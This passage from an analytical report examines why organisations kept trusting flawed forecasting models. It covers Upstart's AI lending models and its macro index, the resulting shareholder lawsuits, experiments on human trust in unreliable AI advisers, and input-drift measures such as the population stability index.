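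On 28 October 2026, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash without admitting wrongdoing. Stempel (2026) reported in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* that insurance would cover about $48 million. The class's law firm, Hagens Berman (2026), said it would ask the court for preliminary approval, after which shareholders could object or leave the class before a final ruling. If the judge approves the settlement, Zillow's managers will not have to explain the overlays under oath at trial.

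## Upstart's AI lending models, 2022–2026

Upstart's software decides whether people can borrow money and what interest rate they pay. Most of its loans are personal loans with no collateral, which Americans use mainly to pay off other debts. Banks, credit unions and investment funds put up most of the money, and Upstart earns fees for arranging and servicing the loans. Zillow adjusted the prices its software produced, but Upstart's managers say they do not overrule their model. Shareholders have sued Upstart at least twice, alleging in 2022 that its model could not adequately account for changes in the economy and in 2026 that a newer model overreacted to them.

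### How the models set approvals and rates

In its 2024 letter to shareholders, Upstart reported that 91% of its loans that year involved no human work on its side. Its models use thousands of facts about the borrower and the loan, far more than the mortgage default equations of the 2000s did. They also estimate the chance of default separately for each month, because a borrower who defaults early has repaid very little. In investor day slides from May 2025, Upstart compared two borrowers who each had a 12.65% chance of default over the whole loan. Because the timing of that risk differed, the best interest rate was 16.70% for one and 13.09% for the other.

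The slides also described a borrower with a credit score of 666 and an income of $61,000. A traditional model put the chance of default at 32% and rejected the application. Upstart's model, which also used the borrower's law degree and job as a lawyer for the City of Philadelphia, put it at 2%. The borrower made 21 payments on time and then paid off the loan. Upstart picked this case to impress investors, but it also gave a broader comparison. With defaults limited to 7.5%, the traditional model would approve 27% of applicants and Upstart's would approve 67%.

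That comparison measures what Upstart calls separation, the ability to tell safer borrowers from riskier ones. Calibration is how closely the predicted default rates match the actual ones. A model can rank every applicant correctly and still predict 8% defaults when 14% occur. A recession can cause this error because it makes almost everyone riskier at once.

### How the state of the economy enters a decision

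Each record in Upstart's training data covers one month of one loan and includes the calendar date, so the models can estimate how much of the risk of default came from the borrower and how much from conditions at the time. Since March 2023, the company has published a simplified version of its estimate for conditions as the Upstart Macro Index (Upstart, 2023). A reading of 1.0 means that the economy is causing defaults at their long-run average rate, and 1.25 means 25% more.

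To calculate the index, Upstart uses a reference model to predict how a group of borrowers would have repaid in an unchanging economy, then compares that prediction with their actual repayment. If the model predicts 50 defaults and 70 occur, the index is 1.4. Upstart (2026) explains that its models learn from late payments before any defaults, which come three to five months after the first missed payment. This shortens the outcome delay but doesn't remove it.

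The method attributes to the economy whatever the reference model cannot explain by borrowers' characteristics. If Upstart began to attract borrowers who were riskier in ways its data did not record, the index could rise even if the economy had not changed. Upstart warns that the index is specific to its own borrowers.

Upstart adjusts its lending models to the latest conditions, which changes predicted losses and therefore rates and approvals. Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of default in an average economy, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. Multiplying the borrower's risk by the index, which simplifies what Upstart's models do, gives these results:

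| Index | Predicted chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0% | Approve at a low rate |
| 1.40 | 14.0% | Approve at a higher rate |
| 1.58 | 15.8% | Refuse |

The borrower's job, income and debts are the same in every row. A safer borrower, with a 5% chance of default in an average economy, would get a loan in all three cases but would pay more as the index rose.

Small errors in the index can change the lender's decision on applicants near the approval cutoff. In spring 2026 Upstart (2026) revised its March reading from 1.42 to 1.37. For someone with a 10.6% risk in an average economy, the revision would have lowered the predicted risk from 15.1% to 14.5%, changing the lender's decision from refusal to approval.

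### The turn in 2022

In mid-2021 borrowers were repaying unusually well, and Upstart later put the average index for that year at about 0.8. Then government stimulus ended and interest rates rose. Co-founder Paul Gu recalled on an Upstart podcast for lenders that by mid-2022 almost every type of borrower was doing worse than expected. If a lender prices a loan for an index of 0.8 and the index then rises to 1.4 and stays there, defaults will be 75% higher than predicted. The lender can charge new borrowers more, but existing loans keep their old rates.

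Outsiders could see the change early. On 22 March 2022 S&P Global (2022) reported that David Chiaverini, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, had downgraded Upstart's shares because late payments were increasing on recent pools of 2021 loans. Shareholders sued on 13 May. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, they alleged that the model could not adequately account for factors such as interest rates, which affect the price loans sell for. As a result, they said, fewer applications were turning into loans and Upstart would probably have to fund loans itself.

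This allegation is partly about the return investors require, which can reduce lending even if the default forecast is right. If a lender expects to lose 8% a year to defaults and investors want a 5% return, borrowers must pay about 13% before fees. If investors then want 9%, borrowers must pay about 17%, and more of them will turn the loan down.

The original case ended in July 2022, but a related one continued in Ohio, where the judge dismissed only part of it in September 2023. On 27 March 2025 the judge allowed shareholders to sue as a group over what they call a $2.7 billion insider share-selling scheme (Price, 2025, *Upstart Investors Land Class Cert. In Insider Selling Suit*). The case was still open in June 2025.

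### How the loans performed

After these losses, Upstart rebuilt how its models account for the economy. In its 2024 letter, it reported that in a backtest on the period since 2022, its newer tools would have avoided 55% of the excess defaults and brought predictions fully into line with the economy 12 months sooner. Upstart developed these tools after the downturn began, so the backtest probably overstates how well they would have worked.

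Later loans have done better, according to Upstart. The same letter described car loans made in 2024 as performing at or above expectations. In Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Gu said that loans from the last twelve quarters returned an average of 608 basis points more than US government bonds, and that every quarter's loans beat the bonds by at least 270 basis points. This average goes back only to about the start of 2023, so it leaves out the loans from 2021. It also includes loans that borrowers had barely begun to repay, so part of the return must be a forecast.

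### Model 22 and the missed revenue forecast

In February 2025 Upstart forecast revenue of about $1 billion for the year. In early May it launched Model 22, a new version of its lending software. The conversion rate, the share of applications that become loans, rose from 19% in the first quarter to 24% in the second. On 5 August the chief executive, Dave Girouard, said the gains came "first and foremost from Model 22" and not from a better economy. Upstart raised its revenue forecast from $1.01 billion to $1.055 billion.

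That summer the index rose by almost 0.2, and Upstart's software approved fewer people, charged higher rates and sometimes offered smaller loans. Upstart received more than 2 million applications between July and September, over 30% more than in the previous quarter, but the share that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. If the share had stayed at 23.9%, the same number of applications would have produced about 69,000 more loans. Not all of that difference came from the rise in the index, because the mix of applicants also changed.

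Fee revenue fell about 6% short of Upstart's internal expectations. Extra interest on loans Upstart held offset much of the shortfall, so total revenue of $277 million was only $3 million below forecast. On 4 November Upstart cut its revenue forecast for the year to $1.035 billion, and its shares fell 9.7% the next day.

Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records several explanations from executives. Girouard said the model had moved quickly and was "maybe overreacting", though the system was behaving as designed. Sanjay Datta, the finance chief, added that borrowers were repaying faster, which reduced the interest each loan would earn and led the model to charge more. Gu attributed part of the reaction to sampling error and said Upstart had since found ways to cut that error by about half.

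The executives' statements about how far managers had intervened are harder to reconcile. Girouard said, "In our view, the model is always right," and "we don't overrule the model". But Gu said that Upstart had been "knowingly making a choice with our model" to be a little more conservative on credit earlier in the quarter. Both statements could be true if managers had decided in advance how strongly the model should respond to bad news, then accepted the results. If they had tightened the model during the summer, the caution was at least partly an overlay.

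### What the 2026 suit alleges

On 7 April 2026 a shareholder, Anthony Dunn, sued Upstart and four executives in California. Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* alleges that Model 22 "frequently overreacted" to negative economic signals, and that the executives overstated its accuracy and hid its effect on revenue. The complaint notes that the executives raised the revenue forecast more than a third of the way through the quarter that had disappointing results. Girouard, Datta and Gu sold shares worth about $15 million between May and November.

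Unlike the executives, the complaint attributes the overreaction to Model 22's method of separating borrowers by risk. Gu said separation was better than ever and described a problem with calibration. Such a flaw could have existed before Model 22 and continued after it. The complaint also inserts "Model 22" in brackets before "system" when it quotes Girouard's remark that the system was behaving as designed.

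The suit will also depend on what the executives knew on 5 August. Girouard said the index rose in July and August. At the time, Upstart published each month's reading well after the month ended, but the executives may have had internal figures sooner. The case is before Judge James Donato, and shareholders had until 8 June 2026 to apply to lead it, according to Kessler Topaz's *Upstart Holdings, Inc. (NASDAQ* (2026).

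The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about lawsuits against company directors, found it surprising that a lender got into trouble because its model was too strict. The damage to Upstart was small compared with Cisco's or Zillow's losses. Upstart's 2025 revenue was $1.04 billion, above its February and November forecasts and 1% to 2% below its August forecast.

### The cost of reacting quickly

Measurement error can make a model overreact. Suppose Upstart estimates the index for a group of borrowers from 400 late payers. Chance will typically move that count by about 5%, or 0.07 on an index of 1.4. With 100 late payers, the typical error doubles to 0.14. Gu wanted the models to respond separately to groups such as federal employees or service workers, but smaller groups produce noisier figures. The same noise can make a model underestimate risk, so chance may also have contributed to the high conversion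 rate that Upstart credited to Model 22 in August.

A model can also measure a change correctly but adjust its forecast too much because the change doesn't last. The risk of a three-year loan depends on the average state of the economy over its term. Suppose the index rises from 1.40 to 1.58 and the increase then fades by a tenth each month. The index averages about 1.45 over 36 months, so the borrower in the earlier example has a 14.5% chance of default and should get the loan. If the rise lasts, the chance is 15.8%.

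| | The rise fades | The rise lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower's actual chance of default | 14.5% | 15.8% |
| Model that assumes the latest conditions will last | Wrongly refuses | Rightly refuses |
| Model that assumes the rise will fade | Rightly approves | Wrongly approves |

As with the boom in online shopping in 2020, the early data look the same whether a change is temporary or lasting. A model that treated the 2022 rise in credit risk as temporary would have kept approving bad loans. Upstart then built its models to respond as fast as possible, and in 2025 they responded to a rise that soon reversed. Upstart acknowledges that it cannot accurately forecast the economy.

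Girouard argued that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts, "because it did revert". But the caution turned out to be excessive precisely because the index fell back. A better argument is that a lender can lose thousands of dollars on a bad loan but gives up much less profit by refusing a good one. How much caution that justifies depends on how many good borrowers the lender refuses for each bad one, which is hard to find out.

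### Borrowers who leave no record

Upstart's records include losses from borrowers who default, but they can't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Zillow could look up what the homes it failed to buy later sold for, but there is no repayment record to check for a loan that nobody made.

Low default rates cannot show whether a model is too cautious, because excess caution also lowers them. Suppose 90 borrowers each have a 6% chance of default and another ten each have a 14.5% chance. If the lender approves all 100, it can expect about 6.9% to default. If it refuses the ten, the expected rate falls to 6%, even if lending to them would have been profitable. Girouard defended the third quarter by citing "exceptional credit performance", but an overcautious model would also have produced it.

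An analyst on the November call noted that two rivals, LendingClub and SoFi, had grown strongly in the same quarter. Girouard replied that a lender can always find a way to grow. If the loans those rivals made that summer perform well, that will suggest Upstart was too strict, though the rivals may have had different applicants.

Late in 2025 Upstart launched two models, M24 and M25. It trained M25 partly on similar loans that its past applicants had taken from other lenders, which supplied some of the missing outcomes. Together the two models improved Upstart's accuracy measure by about 1 percentage point on its own past loans, and by more than 100 times as much on loans it had not won. The larger gain suggests that Upstart had known little about these borrowers. The method still leaves out applicants whom every lender refused, and those who borrowed elsewhere may have had different rates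 and repayments than they would have had with Upstart.

A lender could also approve a random sample of applicants who just miss its approval cutoff and track how many default, but this would be slow and expensive. If the model predicts that 15.8% will default and the true figure is 14.5%, a trial with 1,000 borrowers should produce about 145 defaults instead of the predicted 158. Chance alone typically moves the count by 11, so the lender might need 10,000 borrowers to detect the error, and it would have to wait years for the final results.

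### Results in 2026

In February 2026 Upstart forecast revenue of about $1.4 billion for the year, assuming the index would stay between 1.4 and 1.5. Gu took over as chief executive in May. Lending in the second quarter was 50% higher than a year earlier (PYMNTS, *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch*, 2026). Upstart plans for its own national bank to replace its partner banks as the main originator of its loans, while investors would continue to buy them (Pape, *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, 2026).

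On 8 July Upstart (2026) published an index reading of 1.49. In August it kept its revenue forecast, as StockStory's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) Exceeds Q2 CY2026 Expectations, Stock Jumps 11.3%* (2026) reported. On 3 November it cut the forecast to $1.35 billion, although third-quarter revenue had grown 34% from a year earlier, to $370.5 million. Gu blamed economic pressure, according to StockStory's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026).

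The index that day was 1.53. For the borrower in the earlier example, the increase since July would have raised the predicted risk from 14.9% to 15.3%, enough for a refusal.

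## Why organisations kept trusting the forecasts

Upstart's software tightened lending within weeks of a bad signal in 2025, while most of the other organisations took months to react. In the table below, the first visible warning is the earliest sign that someone at the time could have read as trouble. The first effective action is the earliest step that cut new commitments or stopped people relying on the output.

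| Case | First visible warning | First effective action | Gap | Had people pushed the forecast the way they wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2000: order backlog has quadrupled in a year | April 2001: write-off and job cuts | 7 months | Unclear, though pay rewarded growth |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stress test | Late 2007: refitted equations would have revealed a capital shortfall | September 2008: government takes control | About 10 months | No, but the assumed path of house prices was mild |
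| Credit ratings | January 2007: Moody's reports unusually fast foreclosures | September 2007: Moody's new CDO ratings allow for coming downgrades | 8 months | Yes, at one unnamed agency |
| Michigan hospital's sepsis alerts | Spring 2020: first COVID-19 patient | April 2020: alerts switched off | 3 to 4 weeks | No |
| Zillow | June 2021: repair backlog in one market is more than twice its usual size | October 2021: no new contracts | 4 months | Yes, according to former employees |
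| Upstart, 2022 | March 2022: an analyst points to late payments | Models rebuilt, date not public | At least a year, judging by Upstart's backtest | No evidence of it |
| Upstart, 2025 | July 2025: its economic index rises | The same quarter: software approves fewer loans | Weeks | Executives chose some extra caution |

Both dates are debatable. S&P employees were complaining about their models in March 2005, and counting from then would lengthen the rating agencies' gap to two and a half years. Counting from the first warning by outside analysts would shorten Zillow's gap to two weeks. Amazon, Peloton and Shopify are left out because their executives' statements do not show when the first sign appeared that the online boom was ending.

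### The outcomes had not arrived

Delays in learning outcomes do not fully explain why organisations kept trusting their forecasts. The French electricity forecasters learned their error every day and corrected their forecasts almost as soon as the outcomes came in. Mortgage lenders were slower to correct theirs, even when they had the outcomes. Before they made the disastrous loans of 2006, the two-year record of their 2003 loans could already have shown them that older equations predicted too few defaults.

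Experiments can isolate the effect of delayed outcomes by showing people the outcomes or withholding them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss five questions, mostly on physics and probability, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On the first four, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which the student had been unsure about, the model always argued against the student's view. It persuaded 95% of the students it had always advised correctly and 61% of those it had always misled.

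The students with a reliable adviser most closely resemble an organisation whose forecasts have been good for years. On the fifth question, the model gave 24 of them an argument for a false answer, and 23 accepted that answer.

People were much better at telling good advisers from bad ones when they received feedback. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who learned the correct answers followed accurate advisers 67% of the time and inaccurate ones 21%. Without feedback, people followed accurate advisers 38% of the time and inaccurate ones 48%.

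But even when people see outcomes immediately, they may not fully adjust to a change in an adviser's accuracy. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 260 students classified ships with an automated aid. In one, the aid's accuracy was 90% for 40 decisions, then fell without notice to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40. After every decision, the students saw whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Across the experiments, their estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind the true accuracy and never fully caught up. One of the learning models they tested is exponential smoothing under another name, and it lags in a similar way.

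*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 100 participants chose chess moves with an AI's advice. After twenty positions, the share of correct advice rose from 20% to 80% for one group and fell from 80% to 20% for the other. The players whose advice got worse chose a good move in 70% of positions just before the change. This fell to 21% over the next five positions, almost exactly the AI's own accuracy, then rose to 33% over the following five. The moves they chose before seeing any advice did not get noticeably worse.

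Of the 48 players in that group with adequate scores beforehand, four got back to 90% of their earlier level within ten positions. That standard is harsh, because good advice had raised their earlier scores, and even a player who ignored the AI entirely might not have met it. A more informative result is that players had begun to discount the advice within about five positions but still did badly.

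People's stated trust in an automated aid can differ from how much they rely on it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people to judge 300 times whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange. An aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the others. Participants received no feedback, and their trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. But they switched to the aid's answer slightly more often as its accuracy rose, and slightly less often as it fell. An executive's stated trust in a model may therefore not show whether they have come to rely on it more or less.

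Asking people repeatedly how accurate they expect an AI to be can still miss some of what they learn. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined 7,200 decisions by 240 people who learned each time whether an AI had been right. In 67.3% of cases, their stated belief about its future accuracy did not change. When it did, the average change was nearly as large as probability theory recommends. Some of the unchanged answers may be due to rounding. Suppose someone's belief that an AI is right 80% of the time rests on ten earlier observations. One more success should raise it only to 82%, a change many people would not bother to report, while a failure should lower it to 73%. Consistent with this, people in the study were more likely to revise their belief when the result was further from what they expected.

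The lenders and Zillow could not simply look up their errors because they had to wait for outcomes, while a hospital could act sooner because its outcomes arrived faster. This delay does not explain the whole gap, because people in these experiments saw the outcomes within seconds and still corrected only part of their error.

### How strongly people react to a sign of change

How strongly people should react to a surprising figure depends on how often conditions change and how reliably the figure indicates a change rather than noise. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) tested whether people take both into account. They told 40 participants at the University of Chicago that a computer would draw ten balls, starting from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn with the colours reversed. After each draw, participants estimated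 the probability that it had switched, and earned more for accurate estimates.

The screen always showed the contents of the urns and the chance of a switch. The urns held 60%, 75% or 90% of their main colour, and the chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, which made twelve conditions. If the first ball is blue, the correct odds that the switch has happened are

$$\frac{q}{1-q} \times d$$

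where $q$ is the chance of a switch and $d$ is how many times likelier a blue ball is after a switch than before. With $q$ at 2% and 60% urns, $d$ is 1.5 and the probability is 3%. With $q$ at 20% and 90% urns, $d$ is 9 and the probability is 69%. The same blue ball is close to worthless evidence in one setting and strong evidence in the other.

Participants distinguished far too little between these settings. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, because people focus on the signal and neglect the system that produced it. The model they fitted to the answers implies that participants treated a 2% chance of a switch as if it were about 3.4%, and a 20% chance as if it were about 10%. Overall, participants reacted too little to blue balls in eleven of the twelve conditions, and they underreacted most where switches were frequent and the balls were informative. They learned after each round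 whether and when the switch had happened, but they improved only in the first quarter of the session.

Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, found the same pattern when people forecast demand. Their benchmark is the smoothing rule from the first section, in which the forecast moves by some fraction of the latest error. The best fraction depends on the size of lasting changes, $c$, relative to temporary noise, $n$:

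$$\alpha^* = \frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4/W}}, \qquad W = \frac{c^2}{n^2}$$

If no changes last, $W$ is zero and a forecaster should ignore every error. If lasting changes are four times as large as the noise, the forecast should move 94% of the way to the latest figure. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”*, repeated these two conditions with students at two universities.

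| | Best weight on the latest error | Original study | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting changes | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Lasting changes four times the noise | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The results only partly fit the cases. Cisco had grown by at least 31% every year, and American house prices had not fallen nationally since the Depression. System neglect predicts that people in such stable conditions will react relatively strongly to new information, but managers in both cases reacted slowly. The theory better explains slow reactions at a company in a turbulent market. It may also apply to Upstart's designers, whose software reacted strongly in 2025 to a noisy index that soon fell back.

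What people knew may explain the difference. Massey and Wu told participants the chance of a switch and exactly how informative each ball was. Nobody could have told Moody's the chance of a national fall in house prices, and the agency had no clear evidence that conditions had changed until borrowers stopped paying.

### A warning that looked like success

Some of the earliest warnings were figures that managers had been hoping to see. Zillow wanted more owners to accept its offers, and when acceptances rose, it announced that it was back on track. But acceptances would rise whether Zillow had begun to overpay or had merely stopped offering too little. Suppose its managers had thought there was a 20% chance that they were overpaying. If the rise was equally likely in both cases ($d = 1$), that probability should have stayed at 20%.

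Cisco's order backlog was also unreliable evidence of demand, because it grew whether customers needed more routers or ordered each router twice. Subprime default rates fell between 2001 and 2003 while the forecasting equation's error grew. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their stress test every quarter, but they would have done so whether they were safe or the test was out of date.

If managers mistake a warning for success, we would expect them to commit more money after it appears. Cisco's inventory doubled between July 2000 and January 2001, and Zillow bought two and a half times as many homes in the third quarter of 2021 as in the second. Inattention or a general reluctance to act would not easily explain this, because both companies were acting quickly in the wrong direction. Mistaking a warning for success is a weaker explanation for the rating agencies' behaviour in 2007, when falling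 prices for subprime securities looked like bad news to everyone.

Past success can also make people less willing to change course. *The Paradox of Success* (2000), by Pino Audia, Edwin Locke and Ken Smith, followed American airlines and trucking companies over ten years that included deregulation. After deregulation, the companies that had done best before were more likely to keep their old strategies, which hurt their later performance. Successful companies may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also ran a laboratory study. In that study, people who persisted when they should have changed were more satisfied with their past results, more confident that their strategy was right, and less inclined to ask critics for information.

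Holland and Neyedli (2025), *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, also found that first impressions lasted. They repeated the blue and orange task with 80 people, who now learned the true answer after every image. Those who began with a perfect aid reported more trust in it throughout than the other group did in theirs, even over the last 50 images, when it was no better than a coin toss and the other group's aid had become perfect. Performance rose and fell with the aid's accuracy in both groups, but more steeply among those who had started with the perfect aid, which suggests that they depended on it more.

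Cisco's managers had seen a decade of growth, so it is plausible that they kept to an approach that had worked. This explanation is less plausible for Zillow, which had been buying homes for only three years and whose trouble came from a sharp change of approach in 2021.

### Acting was costly to the people in charge

Sometimes people saw the problem. An organisation may still reasonably leave a forecast alone, because changing it takes staff time, new approvals and explanations to customers. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) sets out a model of this for online platforms. In its simplest form, the loss from an outdated policy equals the square of the distance between what the policy assumes, $m_0$, and what the latest evidence suggests, $m$. If a change costs $K$, the platform acts only when

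$$(m - m_0)^2 > K, \quad \text{or} \quad |m - m_0| > \sqrt{K}$$

Errors below this threshold persist even though everyone can see them. The threshold doubles when the cost of acting, $K$, quadruples. For example, raising $K$ from 4 to 16 raises the error the platform will ignore from 2 to 4.

In this model the platform bears both the cost of changing and the loss from not changing. In several of the cases, these fell on different parties. A rating agency that tightened its standards lost fees straight away, while investors would bear the losses on generous ratings years later. OFHEO needed a public rule-making to change a parameter and depended on a Congress that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lobbied heavily. At Michigan's hospital, by contrast, the committee could easily switch off the alerts, and the nurses who suffered from them could complain to it directly.

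The best evidence that incentives played a part comes from Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's department for rating new CDOs was more optimistic than its department for monitoring them. Both departments faced the same delayed outcomes and misleading signals, so incentives are the obvious candidate to explain the difference, although the departments may also have differed in staff and routines.

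Moody's changed its rules as soon as Eric Kolchinsky's warning reached the head of credit policy, which also suggests that the problem was not a lack of knowledge. Cisco's managers earned more when revenue grew, but no public record shows that anyone there understood the scale of the duplicate orders and kept buying parts anyway. Zillow's chief executive had reportedly heard about the repair backlog by August, but pausing purchases then would have put the company further behind Opendoor.

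### Decisions blamed on the forecast

People in experiments are quick to abandon software, and anyone who argues that managers simply trusted theirs too much has to explain why. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose whether to stake their pay on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the algorithm at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a forecasting experiment by Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make a single error, while a similar human error had little effect.

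*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), however, found in six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two sets of findings are compatible if people trust software until they see it fail. Their trust would then depend on when errors became visible. Zillow's managers could see few failures while outcomes were still pending. Once the losses were clear, the company gave up the entire business within about a month of the first outside warning.

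A company can also keep an algorithm and change its output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), a follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, found in three paid forecasting studies that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Similarly, many participants in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* adopted a pricing algorithm and then set different prices from the ones it recommended, especially when following it looked expensive.

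Planners routinely adjust statistical forecasts after hearing from sales, marketing and logistics staff, according to *Use and misuse of information* (2016), a working paper on sales promotions. The paper warns that much of what these staff pass on has no predictive value or an unknown one. Adjusting a forecast on this basis gives opinion the authority of a model, and managers can blame the forecast when the number proves wrong.

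This describes the unnamed rating agency well. The agency added AAA ratings beyond what its model allowed, and a faulty model cannot excuse those. It probably also describes part of what happened at Zillow, where Rich Barton blamed the difficulty of forecasting and former employees described additions of 7% or more. Amazon executives openly said they had built for the high end of the range.

But sometimes the forecasts themselves were wrong. OFHEO added no overlay to its stress test. The rating agency did use overlays for mortgage CDOs, but they did less damage than the inputs to its model did, so an investigator who looked only at the overlays would miss the larger fault.

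### The warnings that were right to ignore

Every main case except Upstart's in 2025 is documented because an organisation lost a great deal of money by reacting late, or because a crisis had already attracted researchers. When a company ignores a warning and turns out to be right, there is no lawsuit or inquiry to record it. Including such companies would change the table at the start of this section, but nobody knows by how much.

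Reacting to a change that never comes can also harm a company. Massey and Wu contrast Xerox with the bicycle maker Schwinn. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to an X-ray-based manufacturing method, took this for a lasting shift in the industry and moved significant resources to follow them, but the shift did not happen. Schwinn had made the opposite mistake a decade earlier, when it dismissed mountain bikes as a fad. It lost its lead in the American market and eventually went bankrupt. Massey and Wu advise caution with such examples. Schwinn's mistake is better known as a business failure partly because Xerox survived its own.

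Suppose organisations receive 1,000 warnings, of which 100 reflect a lasting change. Their managers cannot tell these from the rest and ignore 80% of each group.

| | Lasting change | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 80 | 720 |
| Acted on | 20 | 180 |

The managers who ignored a warning were right nine times in ten, but a researcher who collects disasters will find only the 80 in the first cell and may conclude that managers are stubborn. Whether ignoring warnings was a good policy depends on the costs. If acting on a warning costs $1 million and always prevents the loss, acting on every warning costs $1 billion. Ignoring them all costs $500 million if each ignored change loses $5 million, and $2 billion if each loses $20 million.

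Experiments give some reason to take invisible errors seriously. Kremer and colleagues found that misjudgement hurt forecasters' performance more in stable conditions, where they overreacted, than in unstable ones, where they underreacted. A retailer that overreacts every month ends up with slightly too much or too little stock each time, and these errors don't make the news.

Hindsight adds a further bias. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical episode had ended judged that ending more probable than people who did not know. Cisco's backlog looks ominous to anyone who has read about the write-off, but in September 2000 a real shortage of parts would have produced the same backlog.

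A fair sample would have to select organisations before anyone knew how their forecasts would turn out, for instance by including every lender above a certain size over ten years. Researchers would record each warning on the day it appeared, along with the original forecast, any overlay and what managers did. They would then follow ignored warnings as carefully as the others until it was clear whether the change had lasted, and measure the costs of both acting and waiting. The Bank of England's 2020 survey meets the first condition because it covered most of the British banking sector, whether or not a bank was in trouble, but it did not record warnings, responses or losses.

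Without such a sample, the cases cannot show how often organisations react too late, whether a gap of seven or eight months is unusual, or whether acting on the first warning would have been better on average. They also cannot show which of the explanations above are most common.

Other conclusions do not depend on how the cases were chosen. Forecasts can look accurate when compared with refused offers even while the buyer overpays, and a default rate does not measure how many good borrowers a lender turned away. Both points hold even if disasters rarely result. Griffin and Tang's 916 CDOs included many that held up, and those with larger overlays tended to have worse downgrades later. Kiefer and Mayock tested mortgage equations across good and bad years and found large errors in both directions. The experiments assigned people to good or bad advisers without regard to the outcome, and people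 still adjusted late or only partway. The participants were mostly students and paid volunteers making small decisions over about an hour, so it is unclear how far a committee with months to think and a budget to defend would do the same.

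## How a change in conditions can be detected in a running system

A lender gets its model's prediction within seconds of receiving an application, but it may wait two years to learn whether the borrower repays. It can look for a change in conditions in the applications, the predictions or the repayments. Checking the first two leaves more time to act, but it cannot establish that the predictions have become wrong.

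### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Banks often measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides past cases into bins, such as bands of credit score, and compares the share of old and new cases in each bin:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{\text{bins}} (\text{new share} - \text{old share}) \times \ln\frac{\text{new share}}{\text{old share}}$$

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so bins cannot cancel each other out, and the index is zero only if all the shares match. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 indicates a very slight change and a value above 0.2 a significant one. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses the same formula for systems built from several language models.

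In this example, a lender attracts more applicants with low scores.

| Credit score | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% | 0.14 |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 0.02 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.04 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |

The exact total is 0.201, just enough to trigger an alarm. But suppose the lender's model predicts default rates of 20% for low-score borrowers, 8% for middle-score borrowers and 2% for high-score borrowers, and these are exactly the rates that occur. The next table compares this input drift with a recession that doubles every default rate but leaves the mix of applicants unchanged.

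| | Input drift | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.20 | 0 |
| Predicted defaults | 11.6% | 8.6% |
| Actual defaults | 11.6% | 17.2% |

An index that compares new inputs with old ones can signal a change when the model's forecasts are still right. It can also stay at zero when defaults are twice the forecast, if the inputs are identical to the old ones. More input data would not help in that case.

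Tests with artificial changes confirm that monitoring only the inputs can miss a change in outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) added changes to records of about 590,000 card transactions and hid the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators that needed no outcomes detected every change that affected the inputs, but never detected a change that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets. A detector that used only inputs ranked first on every dataset when the researchers suddenly scrambled the order of the inputs. When they relabelled the outcomes instead, its average rank was 13.1. Real changes often affect inputs and outcomes together, so an input alarm may still be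 a useful early hint.

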